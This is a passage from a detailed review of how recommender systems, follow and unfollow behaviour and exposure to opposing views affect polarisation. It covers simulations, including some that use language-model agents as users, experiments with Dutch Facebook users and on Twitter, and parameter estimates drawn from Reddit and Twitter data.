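An opinion-based recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, regardless of who wrote them. A structure-based recommender ignores content and picks recent posts from the accounts that share the most contacts with the user. It corresponds to the account suggestions in the previous models, although, like the opinion-based recommender, it shows the user a post first.

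Whether opinions or the network splits first depends mainly on how quickly users change their minds compared with how often they unfollow. In two example runs with random recommendations and q = 0.025, opinions split first at a step size of 0.05, and the network split first at 0.005. When influence and unfollowing were about equally fast, opinion-based recommendations made the network more likely to split first.

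The update rule may explain this. Suppose a user at 0 has a step size of 0.05, and five followed accounts post at 0.3. If the ten recommended posts are also at 0.3, the user moves by 0.015. If they are at 0.02, the user moves by less than 0.006. In the second case, the user's opinion changes more slowly, but the user still has ten like-minded authors to follow.

In some cases where influence was much faster than unfollowing, the opinion-based recommender instead made opinions more likely to split first. Among populations that eventually agreed, those with opinion-based recommendations were also less polarised along the way. The paper's claim that such recommendations ultimately intensify polarisation rests largely on network structure. When the network split first, opinion-based recommendations produced 7% more closed triads than structure-based ones. The difference is small, and closed triads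 don't measure how far apart the camps' opinions are.

Reposting had a larger effect. Populations whose networks divided first almost always reached consensus eventually when there was no reposting, but a significant share stayed split when there was. Reposts carry opinions beyond an author's followers, but they can also break links between people who agree. For example, a user at 0 follows an account at 0.3, which reposts something at 0.6. The post is within the account's confidence bound but outside the user's, so the user may unfollow the account even though their opinions are close. In populations whose networks divided first, reposting increased the number of unfollows by 34%.

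### When a platform would have to act

*Segregation Before Polarization* recommends different measures at different stages. Early on, a platform should recommend varied posts within users' confidence bounds and limit reposts. Once groups begin to form, it should suggest accounts through shared contacts if opinions are dividing first. If the network is dividing first, it should recommend posts by content and encourage reposting, in the hope that several groups form instead of two. When the network has stopped changing, the platform should return to suggesting accounts through shared contacts.

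The case for acting early follows from the model's rules. Users follow a new account only when they unfollow one that disagrees with them, and only if the new account's post is within their confidence bound. Once everybody follows like-minded accounts and the camps are further apart than the bound, suggestions from the other side change neither the network nor anyone's opinion.

For the same reason, the late-stage advice is doubtful. In a divided network, accounts that share contacts with a user are mostly in the user's own camp, and Santos and colleagues found that suggesting such accounts creates closed communities. Each of the 1,024 simulated scenarios also used the same recommender throughout, so none tested a switch.

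A platform would also struggle to tell which stage it was in. The paper measures the order of events by an index,

I = ∫ h dP

where h is the segregation of the network and P is the polarisation of opinions, both on scales from 0 to 1. If the network separates completely before opinions start to split, the index is 1. If opinions split completely first, it is 0. The paper acknowledges that this index is available only after the population has stopped changing, when it is too late to choose an early measure.

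### Language models as simulated users

In all these models, a formula determines whom users follow. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) left that decision to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They gave it 500 user profiles based on an American election survey, each including the person's party, ideology, religion and interests. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another account. Half of a user's ten-post timeline came from followed accounts and half from other accounts, with widely reposted posts more likely to appear.

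After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follows were within the same political camp, and the top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). These outcomes are based on follows and reposts, so they measure segregation and attention, not changes in opinion.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, with five runs each. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one account has them all.

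| Platform change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts from other accounts newest first | Follower inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and repost inequality from 0.94 to 0.73 | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The largest following fell from 203 to 132 | Little |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little | Little |
| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Follows within the same camp fell to about 87%, and the advantage of partisan users shrank | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
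| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted somewhat more | Little |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | Little | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

None of the changes removed the segregation. Larooij and Törnberg describe their versions as more extreme than a real platform would accept, and so as upper limits on what such changes could achieve. But the first four affected only half of each timeline, so applying them to the whole timeline might do more.

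They also conclude that segregation, unequal attention and the advantage of partisans arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". But their basic platform has one, which fills half the timeline with posts that other users have reposted widely. The newest-first version tests the claim better. Segregation persisted in that version, which supports the claim, but inequality fell sharply, so the recommender had caused much of the unequal attention.

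### What a simulated user's choice can show

In a formula-based model, the modeller can set the similarity bias to zero and see whether the camps disappear, but a language model has no such setting. When it simulates a Republican who follows other Republicans, it may be reproducing how people behave, or only how its training text portrays Republicans. Larooij and Törnberg got similar basic results with two other language models, so the results are less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, though all three models could share a bias.

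Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, found one such bias. They let 1,000 simulated users at a time choose contacts, argue and update their views on a five-point political scale. Neutral opinions fell from 40% to between 0.4% and 22.5%, depending on the issue, and the left-leaning camp grew larger than the right-leaning one. When the researchers paired users who already agreed, right-leaning users sometimes switched sides, while left-leaning ones did not. Part of the cause was that some users' arguments didn't match their stated positions, as when a supposedly neutral user argued for the Democrats. After the researchers told the language model to check its answers against the user's stated position, the camps became balanced in size, but users still polarised.

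In this simulation too, changing links had little effect once the network was highly polarised. Making users more open to different views worked better, but that result is hard to turn into a policy because a platform cannot instruct its users to be open-minded the way a researcher can instruct a language model.

Comparing a simulation with human behaviour is a stronger check than finding that language models agree. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, ran 13,835 simulated users and compared the effect of adding news to their feeds with an earlier experiment on people. In both, attention to news rose by a similar amount relative to the news added, although the experiment on people measured watching and the simulation measured actions such as likes and follows. The simulation's largest effect, which had no human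 benchmark, came from moving two added news posts to the top of a 40-post feed. This raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of all actions. The language model received each feed as a single block of text, so the increase could partly reflect how it handles the order of a prompt.

These checks do not cover unfollowing after a quarrel. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), simulations with language models reproduce like-minded clusters but have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and produce too little variety of content. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that simulated people vary less than real people and may respond differently from them to social influence. Simulating unusually polite and uniform users could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how often hostility drives people to unfollow each other, and to misjudge any policy meant to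 prevent it.

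## Experiments on how people respond to opposing views

Simulations of feeds, whether they use formulas or language models, have to assume how people react to views they disagree with. Experiments can measure that reaction by recording people's opinions before and after they see an opposing view. Researchers have long suspected that some people respond by moving further from the opposing view. Guess and Coppock (2020) trace this idea to Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who in 1944 reported "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard.

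Platform executives have also disagreed about whether showing users opposing views helps. In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache quote Twitter's Jack Dorsey, who said in 2018 that the company needed to fix its filter bubbles, meaning feeds that mostly show users views like their own. They also quote Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued a year earlier that showing people an article from the opposite perspective deepens polarisation.

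All opinions and gaps below are on the 0-to-1 scale, after conversion where an experiment used another one.

### A formula with room for repulsion

Two numbers in Keijzer, Mäs and Flache's formula determine whether people move towards another view or away from it:

new opinion = x + (α − βd)(s − x)

Here x is the person's opinion, s is the position of the argument they see, and d is the size of the gap between the two. The number α is the fraction of the gap that people close when they almost agree with the argument, and β is how fast that fraction falls as the gap grows. Both are unrelated to the α and β of earlier models. If the result lies outside the scale, the person's new opinion is set to the nearest end.

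If β is 0, people close the same fraction of every gap, as in plain averaging. If β is positive but smaller than α, distance weakens influence without reversing it. If β is larger than α, people move away from any view further than α/β from their own. This distance is called the repulsion threshold. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the threshold is 0.5. A person at 0.2 who sees an argument at 0.4 moves up to 0.26, but an argument at 0.9 moves the same person down to 0.06.

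Before collecting any data, Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 users with random starting opinions. At each step, one user heard from someone in their bubble, the group of users with the most similar opinions. When bubbles were small, the repulsion threshold made little difference. Users agreed with those in their own bubble, and the resulting groups stayed fairly close together unless even slight disagreement caused repulsion. When users could hear from about 80% of the others, a high threshold led the whole population to consensus, while a low one split it into two camps at opposite ends of the scale.

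Dorsey and Zuckerberg could therefore each be right, depending on the threshold. A larger bubble brings together people who would otherwise never have met, and this contact can move their opinions closer together or further apart.

### Two experiments with Dutch Facebook users

To measure the threshold, the researchers recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook advertisements aimed at users interested in politics. Participants used a slider to mark their opinions on development aid and tax deals with multinationals. After a short unrelated task, they read a Facebook post of 100 to 200 words for or against each policy and marked their opinions again. The researchers excluded 35 people who had rushed or paid too little attention.

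The estimates were α = 0.209 and β = 0.259, so people closed at most about a fifth of the gap, and the repulsion threshold was about 0.8. The paper's text gives slightly higher values for α and β, which lead to almost the same results.

| Gap between person and argument | Fraction of the gap closed | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.02 towards the argument |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.04 towards |
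| 0.6 | 5% | 0.03 towards |
| 0.8 | almost 0% | almost none |
| 1 | −5% | 0.05 away |

These estimates imply a shift towards the argument of at most about 0.04, whatever the gap. But participants' answers changed by 0.13 on average, counting changes in either direction, so most of the change was unrelated to the argument's position.

Keijzer and colleagues call their evidence for repulsion weak, and their tables support that judgement. The two estimates have large standard deviations, 0.10 for α and 0.15 for β. If α stayed the same and β were one standard deviation lower, nobody on the scale would be far enough from an argument to move away from it. A simpler version of the model, in which people close about 4% of every gap, fitted the data just as well as the version with a threshold.

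Repulsion is also hard to observe where it should be strongest. A person at 0 who dislikes an argument at 1 cannot give an answer further from it, and 19% of the answers before the argument were already at an end of the scale. The statistical model is meant to correct for this by treating a final answer of 0 or 1 as possibly reflecting a more extreme opinion.

The wording of the argument made a larger difference than its position. Each post used vocabulary that earlier research had linked either to left-wing moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, or to right-wing ones, such as loyalty, authority and purity. For a gap of 0.4, the estimates imply that a very left-wing reader moves 0.17 towards an argument that uses the left-wing vocabulary, while a very right-wing reader moves 0.09 away from it. When the argument uses the right-wing vocabulary, the right-wing reader moves 0.07 towards it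 and the left-wing reader hardly moves. A model that describes each post only by a number for its position cannot represent this difference, because the posts took the same position.

A week later, 62 participants answered the same questions again. The estimated effect had grown, with a shift of about 0.09 from the original opinion at a gap of 0.4. The effect of moral vocabulary was no longer clear. Friedkin and Johnsen's model instead predicts a drift back towards the initial opinion. But the follow-up sample was small, and there was no control group to show how opinions would have changed without the posts.

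In the second study, 272 participants read short statements that people in the first study had written, along with the writer's preferred party. As a control, about a third saw no statement on one of the two topics. Their answers on that topic changed about as much as those of people who had read a statement, so the experiment detected no influence. Its central estimates, α = 0.176 and β = 0.356, would put the repulsion threshold near 0.5, but they are too uncertain to establish that people reacted to the statements at all.

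### The simulation with measured responses

Keijzer and colleagues then returned to their 50 simulated users, drawing α and β at each encounter from the range of values that the first study supported. In 10,000 runs, the larger the bubbles were, the closer together opinions ended up. Under these conditions, less personalisation reduces polarisation.

Part of the reason is that very few encounters cross the threshold. If opinions start evenly spread, only 4% of random pairs are more than 0.8 apart, and the other 96% mostly pull people together. Keijzer and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold for a population that is already divided. Suppose half the users start at 0.05 and half at 0.95. Without bubbles, half of all encounters would span a gap of 0.9, and with the average estimates each would push the listener about 0.02 further away, or as far as the scale allows. Keijzer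 and colleagues add that people with extreme opinions speak up more often, which would also make repulsion more common.

The simulation also relies on the first study alone. The second study's central estimates put the threshold near 0.5, and at that value about a quarter of the initial encounters would push people away from the view they encountered. The calibrated result is therefore a reasonable guess about moderately divided users who read well-made arguments, but weak evidence about a platform where strangers post short statements labelled with their party.

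### Whether distance alone repels people

An earlier pair of laboratory experiments left out arguments and party labels. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) asked 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen for their opinions on 31 issues. Each student then saw one other person's numerical opinion on an issue and answered again, and repeated this seven to nine times with different people and issues.

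Across 617 such exchanges, the more students had disagreed with the other person, the further they moved towards that person's opinion. The estimated shift was about 0.08 at a gap of 0.4 and about 0.17 at a gap of 0.8, where Keijzer and colleagues' formula predicts almost no shift. Students moved away from the other person mainly when their opinions were already very close. Some of these shifts were probably due to chance, since a person who agrees perfectly with someone can only move away.

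Chance may also have exaggerated the effect of distant views. People near the ends of the scale are the most likely to see a distant opinion, and if their first answer was extreme partly by chance, their second will tend to be more moderate whatever they see in between. A control group that answered twice without seeing another opinion would have shown how much of the shift was due to chance.

In the second experiment, 100 students from all faculties exchanged opinions in real time, and in just over half of the exchanges the researchers tried to make them dislike their partner. Before those exchanges, students might learn that the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game or chosen to send them an insulting message. The results barely differed:

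| After seeing the partner's opinion | Usual procedure | With attempt to create dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

Takács and colleagues also checked for a confidence bound. If people ignore distant views, they should be most likely to keep their opinion when the gap between the two views is large, but these students were most likely to keep theirs when the gap was small. In the quarter of exchanges with the smallest gaps, 75% of answers stayed the same, compared with about 51% for all larger gaps, with no rise at the largest gaps. The results therefore do not support the central assumption of bounded-confidence models.

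The conditions favoured agreement, however. Participants could assume the anonymous stranger was a fellow student, and on average they rated even the partners they were supposed to dislike slightly above neutral. The researchers also deliberately left out group identities, which some psychological theories consider the cause of repulsion. Keijzer and colleagues observe that studies of political topics with strong party identification seem to find repulsion quite regularly, while studies of more trivial topics do not. If so, repulsion may depend more on who holds the opposing opinion than on how far apart the two opinions are.

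### How influence changes over several rounds

A feed exposes people to other opinions repeatedly, so their second and third responses matter as much as their first. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) measured such repeated responses in groups of six online workers. In one task, people estimated what percentage of a picture had a certain colour, and in another, how many objects a picture contained. They first answered alone, then had two rounds in which they saw the other five answers and could revise their own. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

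The researchers described each revision by the fraction of the distance to the group's average that the person closed. For most people this fraction was between 0 and 0.5, so they gave more weight to their own answer than to the average. The fraction also tended to fall from one round to the next. In the colour task, the median distance from the group's average fell by 24%, from 5.5 percentage points to 4.2, and then by about 16%, to 3.5.

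Disagreement would eventually have vanished if the fraction had stayed constant, but if each reduction is two thirds of the one before, about 46% of the original distance remains however many rounds follow. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues point out that this could explain lasting disagreement without a confidence bound. Attachment to the first answer, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, would also make the second revision smaller than the first, and three rounds are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

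The researchers also tested how well such a model predicts people whose data they had not used to fit it. A model in which everyone responds in the same typical way had 31% less prediction error in the colour task, and 18% less in the counting task, than one in which nobody changes their answer. To find out how much more a better model could reduce the error, the researchers had 207 people unknowingly repeat some games, with the other players' answers at the same distances from their own as before. People revised their answers differently the second time, and this inconsistency accounted for more than two thirds of the model's remaining error, so even a perfect formula would often be wrong about an individual.

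Estimating colours is very different from forming political opinions. The groups' average was usually closer to the truth than a single answer, so moving towards it was sensible and earned participants money. The researchers had excluded political and religious questions because they needed correct answers to set the bonus. Several other experiments on influence have a similar limitation. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, also used factual questions. They showed 59 people another person's answer and that person's confidence in it. In a simulation built on the responses, some groups converged and others split. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, compared 85 people's numerical answers to 20 questions before and after they saw what others thought.

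### A month of opposing tweets

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from a Twitter experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In late 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. The researchers measured how conservative people were before and after with ten policy questions, each answered on a seven-point scale.

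Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative relative to the control group. Democrats invited to follow the conservative account became 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Republicans' shift, after roughly 720 messages, is 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Bail and colleagues also report an effect of 0.60 points, or 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question about the account's messages correctly. The calculation would produce a larger estimate for these Republicans even if closer attention did not cause a stronger backlash, because it attributes the whole difference between the groups to the people who complied. Under a stricter definition of compliance, fewer people share the same total, so the effect on each appears larger. The Democrats' estimate grows in the same way,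 from 0.02 to 0.14, and remains just as uncertain.

The shift may also have had causes other than exposure to opposing opinions. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that any extra political content would have had the same effect, or that Republicans were reacting to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose messages the account reposted. The messages also came from prominent partisans, whose views are more extreme than those of ordinary voters, and participants were paid to read them. A feed of moderate posts from acquaintances on the other side might have a different effect.

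Later experiments, which also changed the kind of exposure, have not shown the same pattern. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarisation. The two findings are compatible, since people can dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more. *The consequences of online partisan media* reports an experiment that changed how much partisan news people read during the 2018 US midterm campaign. The change had little detectable effect on opinions or on feelings towards the parties, but it lowered trust in mainstream media for up to a year. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable change in attitudes when researchers cut the share of like-minded content in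 Facebook feeds in 2020.

Before the Twitter experiment, some survey experiments had found a related effect, in which correcting a factual error strengthened people's belief in it, but two studies had failed to replicate this, as Bail and colleagues note. Backlash therefore looks more like a reaction by certain people to certain messages and messengers than a general response to disagreement.

### Ten minutes among simulated users

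Placing a human participant in an artificial social network gives researchers some of the control of a laboratory and some of the realism of a platform. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, built a site resembling X and filled it with posts by 30 users simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The topic was universal basic income, on which many people have no firm opinion.

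Each of the 122 participants used the site alone for ten minutes. For some, the simulated users held extreme views and argued aggressively, while for others they were moderate and admitted doubt. The share of posts in the feed written by supporters of basic income also varied between 30%, 50% and 70%.

Neither the tone of the debate nor the balance of the feed had a statistically significant effect on opinions. In five of the six conditions, the average shift was below 0.03. In the sixth, where the debate was hostile and opponents dominated the feed, opinions shifted by an average of about 0.10 against basic income. With only about 20 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size.

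People's perception of the debate changed much more. On a five-point scale for emotionality, they rated the hostile debate 3.58 and the moderate one 2.44. They also wrote fewer comments in the hostile debate, 0.28 per person compared with 0.77. A short visit to a polarised network may therefore barely change people's opinions while making other users seem angrier and more certain.

This design cannot yet measure repulsion. Donkers and Ziegler report the average change in support for basic income, not whether each person moved towards or away from the posts they disagreed with, so opposite reactions could cancel out. The simulated users also wrote all their posts in advance and never answered the participants. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, a longer paper on the same experiment, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) note that experiments for calibrating opinion models typically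 ask for numerical judgements, and that experiments on what drives online polarisation rarely place people in a full social platform. With more participants and simulated users who reply, the method could combine the two kinds of experiment by recording every post a person sees and how their opinion changes.

### Measured and assumed step sizes

The experiments let researchers check what fraction of the gap between their own opinion and an opposing view people close after one exposure. Most modellers simply choose a value for this fraction.

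| Experiment or simulation | Fraction of the gap closed in one step |
|---|---|
| Keijzer and colleagues: one written argument, gap of 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Takács and colleagues: one person's opinion, gap of 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Vande Kerckhove and colleagues: five people's estimates | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Sîrbu and colleagues; De Bruyn and Rocha (assumed) | 0.5 |
| Davidson and Ye, susceptibility of 0.9 (assumed) | Up to about 0.9 for the first video |
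| Davidson and Ye, susceptibility of 0.2 (assumed) | Up to about 0.2 for the first video |
| *Segregation Before Polarization*, two example runs (assumed) | 0.005 and 0.05 |

On questions of opinion, the measured fraction of the gap that people close per exposure is well below the 0.5 common in simulations. At 0.5, a user needs four exposures to a fixed post to close 90% of the gap, compared with 22 at 0.1. In the basic pair model, a lower fraction changes how fast clusters form far more than how many form.

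In Davidson and Ye's model of a video platform, the error could reverse the result, because a stricter feed polarised a neutral population at a susceptibility of 0.9 but not at 0.2. The first video closes a fraction of the gap equal to the susceptibility times the share of it the user watches. If the user watches at least half of the video, the measured fractions of 0.11 and 0.20 correspond to a susceptibility between about 0.1 and 0.4, which is much closer to 0.2 than to 0.9.

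Even these fractions may be too high for ordinary scrolling. Participants had agreed to read a post or consider an answer, and they knew they would be asked for their opinion again. A user who scrolls past a post in two seconds gives it far less attention.

A larger problem is that one response says little about the next. Suppose a user at 0.2 keeps seeing posts at 0.6, and the first one moves the user to 0.24, as in Keijzer and colleagues' first study. Four rules that agree about this first step soon lead to very different opinions:

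| Rule | After 1 exposure | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keijzer and colleagues' formula | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Constant step size of 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Step size of 0.1 that shrinks by a third each time | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen model, susceptibility of 0.2, half the weight on the post | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The laboratory results support the two lower rows. Influence weakened between rounds in Vande Kerckhove and colleagues' groups. Takács and colleagues found that opinions shifted far less after a second exchange with the same partner than after the first, so they question the constant weights in opinion-dynamics models. In both studies, though, people heard repeatedly from the same few sources on the same question. A social media feed supplies new people and arguments, whose influence may last longer.

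The month-long Twitter experiment involved hundreds of exposures, but it compared people who received all of them with people who received none, so it cannot show how the effect built up. To distinguish between the four rules, an experiment would have to vary the number of exposures, measure opinions along the way and measure them again some weeks after the last exposure. Records of online behaviour contain long sequences of exposures, but researchers usually have to infer opinions from what people click, share or write.

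## Parameters estimated from records of online behaviour

To estimate a confidence bound or susceptibility from a platform's records, researchers first assign each user an opinion based on the text of their posts, the accounts they repost or the news sites they link to. They then list who interacted with whom and look for the parameter values that make a model best reproduce what happened next. Opinions and the gaps between them are on the 0-to-1 scale below unless stated otherwise.

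### One user, three explanations

Suppose a user's posts put them at 0.3 every month for a year, and everyone they reply to is also at about 0.3. The user may have a narrow confidence bound or a low susceptibility, or the feed may never have shown them anything else. All three explanations fit the record perfectly, but they give different predictions for a new post:

| Explanation | Opinion after a post at 0.45 | Opinion after a post at 0.6 |
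|---|---|---|
| Bound of 0.2, step size of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Susceptibility of 0.05, half the weight on the post | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Bound of 0.5, step size of 0.5, uniform feed until now | 0.375 | 0.45 |

This user's record lacks the two well-chosen posts that would settle the matter. Even if the feed had shown such posts, outside researchers usually see only replies, likes and reposts, so they cannot tell a post that the user scrolled past from one that never appeared.

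### Recovering parameters that are already known

Modellers traditionally estimate parameters by running many simulations and keeping the values whose output looks most like the data. They can instead calculate how probable the exact record would be under each value, and keep the value that makes it most probable. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2023) tested both methods on simulated data with known parameters, and found the second faster and much more accurate at recovering the confidence bound.

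Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, applied this method to the pair model with a slightly softened cut-off. They assumed that the researcher knows everyone's initial opinion, every encounter and whether each encounter had any influence, which makes the confidence bound easy to recover. For example, if people influence each other when their opinions differ by up to 0.24, but never when they differ by 0.27 or more, the bound must lie between those two values.

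The step size is harder to recover because the record shows only whether an encounter had influence, not how far anyone moved. Even with the bound known, the estimates were about 10–15% too high. Borile and colleagues suggest this is because only successful encounters carry information about the step size. Such encounters are more common when opinions converge quickly, as they do with large steps.

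When both parameters were unknown, some true values produced a "flat valley", a range of combinations that fit the record almost equally well. *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2024) considers a version with repulsion and separate thresholds for leaders and followers, which has four distances to estimate instead of one.

A longer record doesn't always give a better estimate of the confidence bound. Borile and colleagues offer a proof that the error in the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of encounters, but its last step has an inequality the wrong way round. The error keeps shrinking only while people still meet others whose opinions differ from their own by an amount close to the bound. Once the six users in the earlier Hegselmann-Krause example have settled at 0.313 and 0.687, the gap between any two of them is either 0 or 0.374. Any bound below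 0.374 then fits the rest of the record, however long it is.

Estimating parameters is much harder with real records than in these tests, because researchers have to infer the opinions, they rarely know whether an encounter influenced anyone, and the model may be wrong.

### Estimating a bound for each Reddit user

In *Change my Mind*, Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022) estimated individual users' confidence bounds from posts and comments made on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, between May 2018 and December 2019. They trained a text classifier on forums that were openly for or against Donald Trump, and it classified 82.9% of validation posts correctly. A user's opinion each month is the classifier's average score for their posts that month, from 0 for anti-Trump to 1 for pro-Trump.

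The algorithm sorts the people a user talked to that month from the nearest opinion to the furthest. It starts with the user's own opinion, averages in each person's opinion in turn with a step size of 0.5, and finds the point at which the running average was closest to the user's actual opinion the next month. The estimated confidence bound is the distance between the user's own opinion and that of the last person included by that point.

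For example, a user whose opinion is 0.3 talks to people at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and is at 0.46 a month later. Starting at 0.3 and moving halfway towards each person in turn gives 0.35, 0.475 and 0.69. The second value is closest to 0.46, so the estimated confidence bound is 0.3, the distance from the user's starting opinion to the person at 0.6.

Most estimated confidence bounds were below 0.2, but some were close to 1. Users with neutral scores had the narrowest bounds and Democrats the widest. The overall distribution was fairly stable, but it widened temporarily around the congressional elections of November 2018. Each month, the algorithm could not estimate a bound for 40–50% of users, because they had no recorded conversations or no posts in the following month.

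These numbers depend heavily on the assumed step size. With a step size of 0.1, the running averages in the example become 0.31, 0.34 and 0.40. The third is now the closest, and the estimated bound doubles to 0.6. The laboratory experiments on opinions found that people move between a tenth and a fifth of the way across a gap of 0.4, so the true bounds could be much wider than the estimates.

The published algorithm also cannot return the result that nobody influenced the user. A user with an opinion of 0.3 who talks only to someone with an opinion of 0.9 gets a bound of 0.6, even if the user's opinion doesn't change. A user who talks to many people without changing opinion will usually get a very small bound, because at least one of those people almost certainly holds a similar opinion. The estimate therefore partly reflects how many people a user talks to.

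Classification errors could explain some of the difference between parties. The classifier labelled 49% of users Republican and only 17% Democrat. If some users are wrongly labelled Democrats one month, their scores will tend to return towards the more Republican average the next. The algorithm would count this as openness to distant views.

Pansanella and colleagues also report that individuals' bounds were stable over time. Part of their evidence is that the variance of a user's monthly estimates, divided by the mean, mostly lay between 0 and 1. But this ratio always lies between 0 and 1 when the estimates themselves do, so the result is not evidence of stability. The low standard deviations they found are better evidence, although a user who talks to a similar number of people every month might also get similar estimates.

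The method estimates each confidence bound from the same opinion that the bound is supposed to explain, so it only fits past data. A real test would estimate a user's bound from one month of data and use it to predict their opinion in later months.

### How far apart people's contacts are

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of the same Reddit data. They write that the earlier analysis gave "only limited support" for bounded-confidence updating, so they studied whom people interact with instead of how their opinions change.

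The study defined each user's confidence range as the gap between the lowest and highest opinions among the people the user replied to or followed. If the user's own opinion is midway between those two, the range is twice the confidence bound. Besides Reddit, the study used Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination and Twitter discussions of six American political topics. A language model scored the Italian tweets, while in the American discussions a user's opinion was inferred from the leaning of the news sites they shared.

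The table covers users with at least two contacts. The average number of contacts is calculated from the published counts of users and ties, and the last column gives the interquartile range of the estimates.

| Data | Type of tie | Average contacts | Median range | Spread between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, US politics, May 2018 | Replies | 15 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Twitter, vaccination in Italy | Replies | 3 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
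| Twitter, abortion | Follows | 26 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Twitter, second US presidential debate of 2020 | Follows | 23 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Users' confidence bounds vary by about as much as the size of a typical bound, so a single bound for a whole platform would describe few users well.

Comparing the medians across rows is misleading because a range grows with the number of contacts. If opinions were spread evenly and people chose contacts at random, the average range would be 0.33 with two contacts and 0.93 with 26. The vaccination network may have the narrowest ranges partly because its users replied to few people.

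Luan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each real network with random ones in which everyone keeps the same number of contacts. The real ranges were narrower in all three datasets, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. In a stricter comparison, the random contacts also had to span the same range as the real ones. On Reddit, 55–58% of users were still closer on average to their real contacts than to the random ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was generally above 60% in the follow networks. The Reddit result recurred in all 24 months, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

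Users with a narrow range may still be replying to people they disagree with. For example, a user at 0.3 who replies only to people at 0.6 and 0.7 has a range of just 0.1. In the vaccination data, fewer than half of users had an opinion within the range of the people they replied to. Replies can also be hostile, and the data don't distinguish these from friendly ones.

The results do not show that people have a cut-off. Every user has a finite range by construction, because any list of contacts has a most distant member. A gradual preference for similar people, like the similarity bias in Sîrbu and colleagues' model, would also produce narrower ranges than expected by chance. Luan and colleagues found that most users had fewer contacts at greater distances, but the decline was steady for only 3–9% of them, so neither a smooth curve nor a sharp boundary describes individuals well. They acknowledge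 that their data cannot separate users' own choices from the effects of the feed.

### An update rule fitted to French political tweets

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024), in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, estimated the form of the update rule as well as its parameters. They mapped French political Twitter in autumn 2021 from who retweeted whom, and gave each user a position from −1 to 1 on a circle, where the two ends meet. A search algorithm then combined arithmetic and trigonometric functions to find the rule that best described how users moved after retweeting someone. It found the familiar linear rule, in which a user closes a fixed fraction of the gap, with a different fraction for each user. The chance of a retweet fell roughly exponentially with distance, which suggests that influence declines gradually rather than stopping at a sharp confidence bound. An earlier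 version, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), describes the method in detail.

After 30 daily updates, more than 75% of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the real ones. This is a weak test, because if most people hardly change, a forecast of no movement could also do well. For more than 60% of users who moved further than 0.05, the error was less than a quarter of the movement. Chavalarias and colleagues also forecast opinions for the month after the fitting period and report similar accuracy. Pansanella and colleagues did not test their method on new data.

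However, the model predicts a user's position on a map made from retweets. The map places users near the people they retweet, so retweeting someone moves a user towards them even if the user's views stay the same. The linear rule may therefore partly describe the mapping method. The search also used only the two people's current opinions, so it could not have found the lasting attachment to initial opinions that Friedkin and Johnsen's model includes.

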